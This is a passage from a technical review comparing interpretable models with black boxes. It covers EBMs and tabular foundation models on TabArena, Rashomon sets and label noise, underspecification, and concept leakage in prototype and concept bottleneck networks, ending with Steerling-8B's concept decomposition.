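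These ratings imply that a tuned EBM should beat a default random forest on about 81% of datasets, tuned LightGBM on about 29% and TabPFN-3.5 on about 3%. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* stated that most algorithms had similar accuracy on tables, but foundation models have made that claim much harder to defend.

Tuning explains part of the disagreement with the earlier studies. With default settings, the EBM, LightGBM and XGBoost are within 26 points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in their ratings. Tuning and ensembling add about 227 points for LightGBM and 150 for XGBoost, but only 63 for the EBM. A study that used default settings could therefore find a tie, while one that tuned all three thoroughly would find the boosted trees ahead. CatBoost, a third program for boosted trees, is well ahead of the EBM even without tuning.

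Ensembling also makes an EBM harder to read. Averaging the log-odds of several EBMs still gives a sum of curves and heat maps, but there may be more heat maps than in any single EBM. If the software averages probabilities instead, the result is no longer additive in log-odds, so the plots do not describe it exactly.

### How large are the gaps?

Elo ratings can make small differences look large. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that Elo weights every evaluation equally, whatever the scale of the error measure. A win by 0.001 AUC counts as much as a win by 0.1, so a model that always finished just behind its rivals would get a very low rating.

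The gap column gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Taking its averages at face value, the EBM's error is about 4% higher than LightGBM's and 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. If we treat 1 − AUC as the error, the EBM would have an AUC of about 0.896 where LightGBM has 0.900, and about 0.884 where TabPFN-3.5 has 0.900. These figures are rough because the averages combine several error measures and very different datasets. They suggest that the EBM is usually close to boosted trees, and that the best foundation models have a larger but still modest lead.

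The EBM does worse at predicting quantities than at classification. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, its tuned version has a rating of 1,150, against 1,515 for LightGBM and 1,444 for XGBoost. By our calculation from the published win rates, it beats its opponents about 48% of the time on the 38 classification datasets but only 34% of the time on the regression datasets. Because there are so few regression datasets, its rating on them is uncertain by well over 100 points.

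The choice of datasets can even reverse the ranking. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost on regression datasets from PMLB, the collection that Billa and colleagues also used. The same paper introduces TabDistill, which uses a foundation model to identify interacting features and adds terms for their interactions to a GAM. These terms reduced the remaining gap to the black boxes.

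TabArena does not test Rudin's claim about logistic regression, which applies after preprocessing, such as dividing age into sensible ranges. Erickson and colleagues used the columns as they found them and warn that feature engineering, or building better features from the existing ones, could change the ranking. On these columns, tuned LightGBM should beat tuned linear models on about 92% of datasets, so simple models do not automatically match black boxes. But nobody has shown how much of this gap would remain after a project like the one in New York, or how much the same work would help the foundation models.

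Some of TabArena's designers also have an interest in the result. They disclose that two of them helped create an earlier version of TabPFN and that one is affiliated with a company that develops tabular foundation models. Other groups have since produced foundation models with high ratings, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one team's choices.

### Readable predictions from foundation models

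*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, a method that aims to use a foundation model's knowledge to make predictions people can read. TICL³ first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new patient, it uses the foundation model's internal representation to find the most similar past patients, then fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on them. The final prediction uses the sum of the two models' weights. For example, if the shared weight on age is 0.010 per year and the correction is −0.004, the patient's score rises by 0.006 per year of age.

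In 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model it used. It beat CatBoost in 266 of them (69%). TICL³ therefore recovers most of the accuracy of a good foundation model, but it has not been shown to match the best ones, because TabICLv2 is about 400 Elo points below the top of the TabArena leaderboard.

A doctor can see exactly how each feature contributed to a patient's score. But as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the weights do not show how the features affected the choice of similar patients or the weights themselves. TICL³ also gives each patient a different rule. An expert can check an EBM's one curve for age, which applies to everyone, but to find faults in TICL³ they would have to inspect many patients' rules and look for patterns among them.

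*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes KernelICL, which instead makes each prediction a weighted average of past labels. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third died, the predicted risk of death is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. On 55 datasets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

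The method also includes a measure, called perplexity, of how hard a prediction is to check. If four past patients have equal weights and the others have none, the perplexity is 4, and a doctor has four records to look up. If the weight is spread over thousands of patients, looking them up is impractical. Users can adjust the spread, which Miftachov and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and ease of inspection. Although the doctor can see which patients influenced the prediction, a neural network determines which patients count as similar. If it matched them by hospital instead of by illness, their records might not make this obvious.

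GAMformer, a 2024 method that Miftachov and colleagues mention, avoids this difficulty. Its foundation model produces a GAM's curves in a single step, and the predictions come from those curves. A reader can check the curves as in any other GAM, but the model also has the usual limits of a GAM.

### Which models count as interpretable?

The gap depends heavily on how readable the model must be. The 2026 comparison in which LightGBM and the EBM were 0.0014 apart also tested two more compact models. These had 14 to 28 times fewer parts for a reader to examine, and their average AUC was 0.006 to 0.014 lower than that of the EBM and the boosted trees. A hospital that would accept an EBM with dozens of heat maps may therefore lose almost no AUC compared with boosted trees, while one that insists on a short model may lose about 0.01. This estimate comes from a single study, and TabArena can't be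 used to check it because its leaderboard includes no scorecards or optimal sparse trees.

A looser definition of "interpretable" can make the accuracy gap seem to disappear. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a neural network for tables as "fully interpretable". A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the first network's internal activity as a few active features at a time, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these features. Another program then searches for a rule that describes each feature, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under and with less than a certain level of education".

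Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every class equal weight. XNNTab scored at most 0.02 below XGBoost on six of them. On the seventh, a dataset on forest types, it scored 0.878 and XGBoost scored 0.942. They compared it with only two kinds of interpretable model, logistic regression and ordinary decision trees, so the results do not show whether XNNTab is more accurate than an EBM.

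People also probably cannot read XNNTab in the sense that they can read an EBM. Many of the rules that explain its features are incomplete. In one dataset, the rule for one feature covered 76% of the cases that strongly activated that feature, while another's covered only 24%. Some features had no rule at all but still affected the predictions. On the forest data, an average prediction used 115 active features. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete, which is hard to reconcile with calling the model fully interpretable.

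### Does a gap of 0.01 matter?

If one model's AUC is 0.01 higher than another's, it ranks one more pair correctly out of every 100 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. This could be worth a lot of money to a bank that checks millions of payments for fraud. It might make no difference to a hospital that admits every patient with a risk above 5%, because the better model may only improve the order of patients whose risk is far above 5%, who would all be admitted anyway. Two models with the same AUC may also disagree about many patients near the cut-off. A hospital should therefore compare the decisions the models would lead to, as well as their AUCs.

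On one dataset, an AUC gap of 0.01 between two models may be due to chance. If 100 of 1,000 test patients died, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02. Testing both models on the same patients usually makes the comparison more precise, but a small hospital may still not be able to tell which model is better. A benchmark with many datasets can detect smaller average differences, though the average may not apply to that hospital.

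TabArena also deliberately leaves out data with distribution shift, so a shortcut that works on data from the same source still raises a model's score. If a black box's extra 0.01 comes from a shortcut, the hospital will lose that advantage when the shortcut stops working. Shortcuts can inflate an EBM's score too, so the comparison could change in either direction once the models are in use.

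## Why can a simple model be as accurate as a complex one?

On many tabular datasets, an EBM is nearly as accurate as boosted trees, although boosted trees can represent far more patterns. The best-known explanation for this is a reply to Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests and co-invented CART. In a 2001 article on the "two cultures" of statistics, he argued that simplicity and accuracy conflict, and that many different models usually fit the same data equally well.

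### The Occam dilemma and the Rashomon effect

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," in a passage Rudin quotes in her 2025 essay on his article. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

Breiman called the abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crime. He used it to criticize statisticians who fitted a simple model and took it as a description of how nature works. Two of them could fit different models to the same data, find that both passed the standard checks, and reach different conclusions.

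Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undermines the Occam dilemma. If a dataset has many good models that differ widely, some of them are probably simple. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the only simple models he considered were linear models and CART trees. When CART predicted poorly, he blamed decision trees in general, though CART might have missed a better tree. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely finds a tree close to the best sparse ones, even when researchers rerun it on many subsamples of the data.

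Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, offered Breiman a counterexample at the time in a published comment. He wrote that his models performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 features. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

In the New York project, Rudin also found that boosting and support vector machines (another kind of black box) predicted manhole fires and explosions no better than logistic regression.

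These two cases show that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, but not how often to expect this. To estimate that, Rudin and her colleagues needed a way to count good models.

### Counting good models

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training loss is close to the lowest in that class:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

F is the class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven layers of questions. L is the training loss, and θ (theta) is the margin the user will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set. For a class with infinitely many models, the ratio compares volumes instead of numbers of models.

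Take an invented hospital that records whether each of 100 patients is old and whether each has a fever.

| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither old nor feverish | 25 | 3 |
| Feverish only | 25 | 13 |
| Old only | 25 | 14 |
| Both | 25 | 20 |

A model predicts death or survival for each of the four groups, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible models. The best one predicts the more common outcome in every group, so it predicts death for anyone who is old or feverish. It makes 3 + 12 + 11 + 5 = 31 mistakes. With θ = 0.05, the Rashomon set includes every model that makes at most 36 mistakes.

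| Predict death if the patient is | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| old or feverish | 31 |
| old | 32 |
| feverish | 34 |
| both old and feverish | 35 |

The next best model makes 46 mistakes, so the set has four members and the ratio is 4/16, or 25%. The best model uses both features, but two others in the set use only one. If the hospital accepts one more mistake per 100 patients, it can predict from age alone.

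Real classes are much larger. A program called TreeFARMS can list all the good sparse trees for a dataset, and Rudin and colleagues display 1,365 of them for the Florida re-arrest data. For larger classes, researchers estimate the ratio by sampling.

### From many good models to a simple one

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) examines when a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. It considers a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class could be all linear models and the simpler one all scorecards with a few whole-number points.

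In their easiest case, Semenova and colleagues treat the simpler class of models as a random sample of the complex one. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A random sample of 526 has about a 0.5% chance of missing all the good ones. If 5% are good, a sample of 104 has about the same chance. Scorecards are not a random sample of linear models, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Their main argument uses distance instead.

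The distance between two models measures how much their predictions differ. All the models within a distance δ (delta) of a given model form a ball around it. The argument assumes that the loss is smooth, so that a small change in the predictions can change the loss only slightly. It also assumes that the ball around every good complex model contains at least one simple model.

If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of radius δ, it contains a simple model, because the complex model at the ball's centre has a simple model within δ of it. If the set contains ten such balls that do not overlap, it contains at least ten simple models, one in each ball. These simple models should also do nearly as well on new data as in training, because a small class offers fewer chances to fit the training data by luck.

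Semenova and colleagues then measured the ratio on real data. On 38 classification datasets, they increased the depth of decision trees from one layer to seven. At first the lowest training error fell while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. After that the error hardly changed, but the ratio dropped steeply. With error on the horizontal axis and the ratio on the vertical axis, the curve is shaped like the Greek letter Γ. They report this "Rashomon curve" for all 52 datasets, including 14 regression datasets where they used polynomials of increasing degree. The corner of the curve was often a good choice of complexity, since deeper trees added little accuracy.

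The perfect record is less striking because part of the Γ shape is guaranteed. A class of models that contains a smaller class can never have a higher minimum training error than the smaller one. Semenova and colleagues also counted datasets that showed only one arm of the Γ. For example, only the vertical arm appears if a single question separates the outcomes.

In a separate test, Semenova and colleagues compared the accuracy of logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five methods came within about 5 percentage points of each other. The methods sometimes had similar accuracy when the ratio was small, too.

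### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to label noise to explain why real datasets have large Rashomon sets, which may lead to simple models. A label is noisy if the features do not determine it. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he happens to find a job.

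One explanation starts with the variance of the loss. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and someone then flips a quarter of the labels at random. The model is now wrong 30% of the time (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). Because each prediction is either right or wrong, the variance of the loss is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. Flipping the labels therefore raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.21.

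Higher variance makes training results less reliable, because a poor model can more easily score well on the training data by chance. Semenova and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between training error and true error, and one term in that bound grows with the square root of the variance. In this example, that term rises by about 53% if everything else stays the same.

An analyst who tests models on held-back data will notice the larger gap between training and held-back performance and switch to a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this by adding noise to four datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

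A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good. Each extra layer of questions in a decision tree adds many more bad trees than good ones, so the share of good trees falls with depth. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain conditions, including that the data contain enough useless features, and found the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets. A larger share of good models gives the analyst a better chance of finding an even simpler one that works.

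Noise also narrows the accuracy gap between models, regardless of the analyst's choices. If a share p of the labels flips at random, a model's expected error changes from e to p + (1 − 2p)e, so the difference between any two models' expected errors is multiplied by 1 − 2p. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a black box's 4-point lead in accuracy over a simple model falls to 2 points.

Suppose everyone in the invented hospital who is old or feverish dies and everyone else survives. The best model makes no mistakes and every other model makes at least 25, so the Rashomon set has one member. After 40% of the labels flip, the best model makes 40 mistakes on average, and changing its prediction for any one group adds only 5. On those averages, the set has five members, including the rule that uses only age and the rule that uses only fever.

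Semenova and colleagues saw something similar when they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 real datasets. On average, the number of good trees rose. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this, and that they lack tight mathematical bounds.

### Does the theory show that a simple model will do?

The theory can show that an accurate simple model exists without providing a way to find it. Searching for the best tree or scorecard can take impractically long, whereas training a black box is easy. Rudin and colleagues therefore suggest training some black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods.

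A simple model was nearly as accurate as complex ones on a credit dataset that the company FICO released for a 2018 competition. FICO wanted explanations of black boxes, and the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed. Boosted trees were right about 72.3% of the time and an eight-layer neural network about 72.2%. The GOSDT program took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with seven leaves that was right about 72% of the time.

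The proof depends mainly on the assumption that good complex models have simple neighbours. Suppose the loss never changes by more than the distance between two models, θ is 0.05, and the best complex model has a simple neighbour at a distance of 0.03. The neighbour's loss is then at most 0.03 above the best, which is less than θ, so it belongs to the Rashomon set. The neighbour assumption and a smooth loss are therefore enough to show that the set contains at least one simple model, whatever its size. A large set guarantees many simple models. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

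The assumption can also fail, as it does for the machine with three switches, where no GAM comes close to the correct rule. In the proof, a "simple" class is one that is small in a mathematical sense, and its members may still be unreadable. One of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list is for functions with only N different values. If we round a black box's predicted risks to the middle of ten equal bands, every prediction stays within 0.05 of the original. The new function has only ten values, but we still can't see why a patient falls into a particular band.

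The measured ratios are also hard to interpret. In the 2019 experiments, a "large" ratio was about 10^−37 per cent. At that ratio, if the simpler class were a random sample of the complex one, it would need about 5 × 10^39 members to be reasonably certain to include a good model. Real simple classes may do much better than a random sample, but that would be because they approximate the complex class well, rather than because the ratio is large.

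A high ratio in a simple class also does not mean that the class is accurate, because the ratio compares each model only with the best in its own class. If half the patients die, the models "everyone dies" and "everyone survives" are equally good, so a class with only these two models has a ratio of 100% and no ability to predict. The analyst has to test the simpler class on held-back data to show that it is good enough.

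These experiments set the margin θ at 5 percentage points, while the disputed differences between EBMs and boosted trees are often around 1 point. A simple model could therefore be in the Rashomon set and still score lower than the black box on every benchmark.

Having more data also reduces how much noise favours simple models. With 100 times as many patients, the variance term in the bound shrinks to a tenth, so the analyst has less need to choose a simple class to avoid overfitting. A bank with 100 million noisy records can use a more complex model than a hospital with 1,000. Noise still multiplies the differences in accuracy between models by 1 − 2p, which reduces a black box's advantage but does not remove it.

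### Problems without noise

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, where the label is partly random. She considers most problems in computer vision and language processing not noisy, since a photograph that contains a chair, for example, always contains a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, consider this a serious restriction, because machine learning brings its largest benefits where the data are unstructured and single features (such as pixels) have no obvious meaning. They also say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and they doubt that one is easy to construct while interpretability has no precise definition.

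Simplicity and accuracy do not always conflict when the data contain no noise. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classes are so far apart that almost any method does well. But when a complicated rule fully determines the labels, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Rudin and colleagues point out that this situation arises when someone fits a simple explanation to an existing black box. The black box always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise, and a simpler model will probably lose some fidelity. A simple model that predicts deaths as well as the black box does may therefore be easier to find than one that imitates it.

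How noisy a problem is also depends on which features people have collected. Re-arrest looks largely random when the only features are age and criminal record. Better measurements could make it more predictable, and a complex model might then have a larger accuracy advantage over a simple one.

Rudin goes further and writes that complex neural networks have not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Tabular foundation models lead on TabArena, which makes this harder to accept, but the lead is an average over 51 datasets and does not show how much of it comes from noisy datasets.

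### Equally accurate models can use different features

Another consequence of the Rashomon effect, and the more important one for finding shortcuts, is that a model's accuracy does not show which features it uses. In the invented hospital, the rule based on age makes 32 mistakes and the rule based on fever makes 34. Yet their predictions differ for 50 of the 100 patients, those who are either old or feverish but not both.

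Rudin and colleagues found the same thing in the FICO data. They scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit that the applicant was using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23%, and had almost no effect on an interpretable model built from several small scorecards. All three models had similar accuracy. (When features are correlated, scrambling one can understate its importance because another carries the same information, so these percentages are a rough guide.)

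Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the accuracy target do not determine which of many different models training will produce. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) summarises a 2020 study in which D'Amour and his colleagues looked for underspecification in image classifiers, medical imaging, language models and predictions from health records. They trained several versions of each neural network on the same data, usually changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The versions had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test set.

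The researchers then stress-tested each version, checking behaviour that matters in practice but that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. For example, they pixelated the images, changed the gender of pronouns or used scans from a different type of camera. The versions differed much more on these tests than on the ordinary one, sometimes ten times as much. Two medical models with the same test score could therefore perform very differently with a new camera, simply because their random starting numbers were different.

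These networks date from 2020, and the size of the effect may be different in newer ones. But regardless of a network's age, more test cases from the same source cannot show which model relies on a shortcut, as with the network that learned corners instead of stars.

Breiman responded to the Rashomon effect by averaging many models, as a random forest does. D'Amour agrees that this makes predictions more stable, but thinks it leaves the main problem unsolved. In his team's experiments, averaging sometimes helped on stress tests. But when the models differed a lot, the average could do worse than the best single model, because it mixed good rules with bad ones. He recommends stating more precisely what a model has to do, using expert knowledge to rule out some models, and collecting better data.

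Readable models are underspecified too. A short rule based on a shortcut can easily belong to the Rashomon set, but an expert can see the rule. With a list of good trees from TreeFARMS, a user who distrusts one feature can discard every tree that uses it and check whether an accurate one is left. To choose between equally accurate neural networks, the user has to design a stress test, which usually requires some idea of what might be wrong.

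## Do interpretable models match black boxes on images and text?

An expert can reject a decision tree that uses a suspicious column because the column's name shows what it measures. Pixel values have no such names. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is equivalent to a table row with 150,528 columns, each recording the amount of red, green or blue at one point. A GAM could learn a curve for every column, and a reader could plot the curve for red at row 40, position 60. But that point may fall on a bird's beak in one photograph and on a leaf in the next, so the reader could not learn from the curve what the model recognises, even though it would describe the model exactly.

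Words are slightly easier, because most of them mean something alone. But "bad" counts against a film in "a bad script" and in its favour in "not bad at all", so a model that gives each word a fixed weight will get many phrases wrong. Models for images and text therefore have to build larger units from the raw inputs, such as "beak" or "faint praise", and people can interpret such a model only if they can name its units. The names can be wrong, and the prediction can also depend on information the named units do not describe. There is also less reason to expect a simple model to do well, because Rudin counts most vision and language problems as not noisy.

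### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of its training photographs. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers for each position. The model also stores prototypes, for example ten for each species of bird, which are lists of the same length. At intervals during training, each prototype is replaced with the closest matching list from the training photographs of that species, so that it corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at.

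For a new photograph, the model compares each prototype with all 49 positions and keeps the highest similarity score. For each species, it multiplies these scores by weights and adds the results. If the bird's head has a similarity of 3.0 to a sparrow prototype with a weight of 1.2, and its wing has a similarity of 2.0 to another with a weight of 0.9, these add 3.6 and 1.8 to the total for "sparrow". The model predicts the species with the highest total. ProtoPNet's reported accuracy was comparable with that of the ordinary networks it was built from.

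The final sum is easy to follow, but a deep network still produces the similarity scores. A user can see that the model treats two patches as alike, but not whether it does so because of their colour, texture or outline. The position of a patch can also mislead, because in common image networks each position in the grid draws on most or all of the photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the grid need not line up with the image. A prototype that seems to match a wing could therefore be responding to the branch behind the bird.

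### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with words instead of patches. In the version that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network takes a photograph and scores each concept on a fixed list, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", between 0 and 1. A second, usually simple, model then predicts the bird's species from those scores alone. If "curved beak" has a high score but a birdwatcher sees that the beak is straight, they can set the score to 0 and rerun the second model.

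Researchers usually test these models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had, and Koh and colleagues reduced the list to 112 concepts. Researchers train the two parts in several ways. In sequential training, the network learns the concepts first, then the second model learns from the network's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together, so a mistake about the species also changes how the network scores the concepts.

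Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model based on ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. It identified the right species in 72.6% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A later variant, the concept embedding model, stores both a score and a list of numbers for each concept, and it reached 76.9%. These are good results for such similar birds, but they do not show how the models got their answers.

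### Concept leakage

To test how well the concepts alone predict the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained models on the workers' yes-or-no answers, without the photographs. The best model, a small neural network, identified the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. A bottleneck model that has to estimate the concepts from a photograph is almost twice as accurate.

The usual explanation is concept leakage, meaning that the scores carry information their names do not describe. Suppose the score for "curved beak" is always 0.91 for one species of gull and 0.94 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but the second model can use the difference to tell the gulls apart. The 112 scores can carry many such signals, and joint training encourages them because any signal that helps identify the species reduces the loss.

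Concept embedding models can predict the species using extra numbers that the user does not see. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a probe, a simple model that predicts the species from the visible concept scores alone. If the scores contain everything the original model uses, the probe should be about as accurate as that model.

| Model | Concept labels in training | Species accuracy | Probe on concept scores |
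|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | One set per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding | One set per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | One set per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | One set per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |

The probe lost 7 to 15 points on the concept embedding models. It recovered nearly all of this when it could also use the hidden numbers, so a weak probe does not explain the loss. The loss was much smaller for the ordinary bottleneck models, and part of it may come from differences in training. But their visible scores alone predicted the species far better than the workers' answers did, so most of the extra information was in those scores.

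The labels contribute to this. In the standard version of CUB, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's legs are out of sight. These labels match the workers' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but the bottleneck models match the labels about 95% of the time. A model that detected only what a worker would see could not do this. It has to recognise the species from other cues and then predict that species' usual features, which reverses the intended order of predicting concepts first and species second.

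This is a shortcut, like the network's use of corners to tell stars from moons, and high concept accuracy hides it. It also makes corrections unreliable. If the "curved beak" score really tracks the species, the second model has learned to use it as evidence about the whole bird. When a birdwatcher changes the score after looking only at the beak, it no longer means what it meant in training.

### Tests and remedies for leakage

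Saralajew and colleagues tested whether concept scores depend on the parts of the bird they describe by blurring those parts. Blurring the wing, for example, should lower the score for "grey wing". In the concept embedding model, scores fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of these tests, and the small changes in concept scores do little to explain why.

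Rounding every score to yes or no removes small differences, such as 0.91 versus 0.94. It helps little when each species has its own fixed set of labels, because 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to tell 200 species apart. For the ordinary bottleneck model with species labels, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With labels for each photograph, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.1%.

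Sequential training is another remedy, since the network learns the concepts before it receives any feedback about species. But when Saralajew and colleagues trained a larger network only on concepts, a probe could still identify the species from its scores 72% of the time. If concept labels are assigned by species, a model can learn to use the whole bird even when it isn't trained to predict the species.

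They therefore tried to restrict what each score could depend on. They used networks that judge each concept from a single small patch, and they gave every concept its own part of the network. They also calculated scores so that one strong overall response could not raise many of them at once. The size of the patch mattered most:

| Area each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
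|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores predict the species about as well as the workers' answers do, so most of the unexplained accuracy is gone. When Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to this model, species accuracy rose to 55%, but accuracy at detecting the named concepts fell from 90% to 71%.

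The drop from 72% to 43% cannot all be attributed to leakage. A small patch can miss legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a bird or a pattern across its wing. Changing the network may also have had other effects, and 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the workers made mistakes and a yes-or-no answer cannot record how curved a beak is. Some leakage may be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga has argued that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need other information to be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but want people to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before attributing it to the concepts.

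Small patches do not guarantee that the model uses the right part of the image, either. When it was trained on species labels, its strongest evidence for a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but for a body concept it was near the body only 18% of the time. The model often inferred the colour of the body from the head, which is distinctive. Training on labels for each photograph raised the figure for body concepts to 46%, but the figure for tails was only 8%.

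### Concepts without human labels

Labelling 112 concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, and many subjects have no such dataset. Later versions therefore ask a language model to list the visible features of each class, such as "a long orange beak" for a puffin. A second model, trained on captioned pictures, scores how well each phrase matches a photograph, and a simple model predicts the class from these scores. This avoids labelling by hand, but it also means that nobody has checked the concepts against the photographs. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test in which Jeon and colleagues deleted the region that a concept described, and the concept scores of these "label-free" models kept 87–90% of their value.

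*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that also needs no hand-labelled concepts and learns from a black-box "teacher". It was as accurate as its teacher on most of six image datasets. It came within two percentage points of the teacher on sets of dog breeds and skin conditions, and did better on a set of 102 kinds of flower. These are the developers' own results, and several of the datasets have ten classes or fewer, which makes them easier than CUB.

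Matching a black box in this way is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an experiment with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of the numbers that a trained network uses to represent a photograph, then trained a classifier on those sums. As they added more sums, the classifier's accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck.

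This happens because a bottleneck with enough concepts can preserve everything in the original network, whatever the concepts are called. Suppose the network describes a photograph with two numbers, a and b, and the random "concepts" are 2a + b and a − b. Adding them gives 3a, so a classifier can recover a and then b. Naming the two concepts "beak" and "wing" wouldn't change the accuracy. *AnyBottle* uses far fewer concepts than earlier methods, which limits this effect, but only a test of the concepts themselves can rule it out.

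As of October 2026, the accuracy gap for images therefore depends on what counts as interpretable. If named scores are enough, the gap can be two points or less on small datasets. If each score has to come from a small part of the picture, accuracy on CUB is about 29 points lower than that of a similar model that uses the whole bird.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A list of 112 concepts can cover a fair amount of what distinguishes bird species, but no list covers everything a language model needs, such as grammar, spelling and facts. Concept bottlenecks for text therefore usually include unnamed channels. The largest example described here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026.

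Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns the text into a hidden state, or a list of numbers, for each position. A final layer then converts the hidden state into a score for every possible token (a word or part of a word). Before this layer, Steerling-8B rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

hidden state = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model uses about 33,000 named concepts, such as topics and tones of voice, about 100,000 unnamed concepts that it learned in training, and a residual that covers whatever is left over. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of contributions from these three parts. In an invented example, a score of 7.0 for the word "goal" consists of 3.0 from the concept "football", 2.5 from discovered concepts and 1.5 from the residual. These contributions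 are exact, whereas a post-hoc explanation would only estimate them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), Guide Labs' technical report, describes how the model learned the named concepts. An automated system labelled about 11 billion short chunks of text, but did not mark which words expressed each concept. Training therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in a chunk. If the model gives "football" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, the probability for the chunk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64. If the chunk is labelled "football", training pushes this probability towards 1.

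In a pilot study, people rated how well concept names fitted lists of typical words. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The system's names therefore suit the labelled text, but the study did not test whether they also describe what Steerling-8B later learned to do with the concepts.

### Does the concept module reduce performance?

The fairest way to measure how much a concept module reduces performance is to train the same model with and without it. Madsen and colleagues did this for small models over a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that the loss is small and does not grow with scale. This is difficult to judge from the smallest models, because the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicaps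 the smallest models, so the fitted curves probably show models with concepts improving faster than they would at larger sizes.

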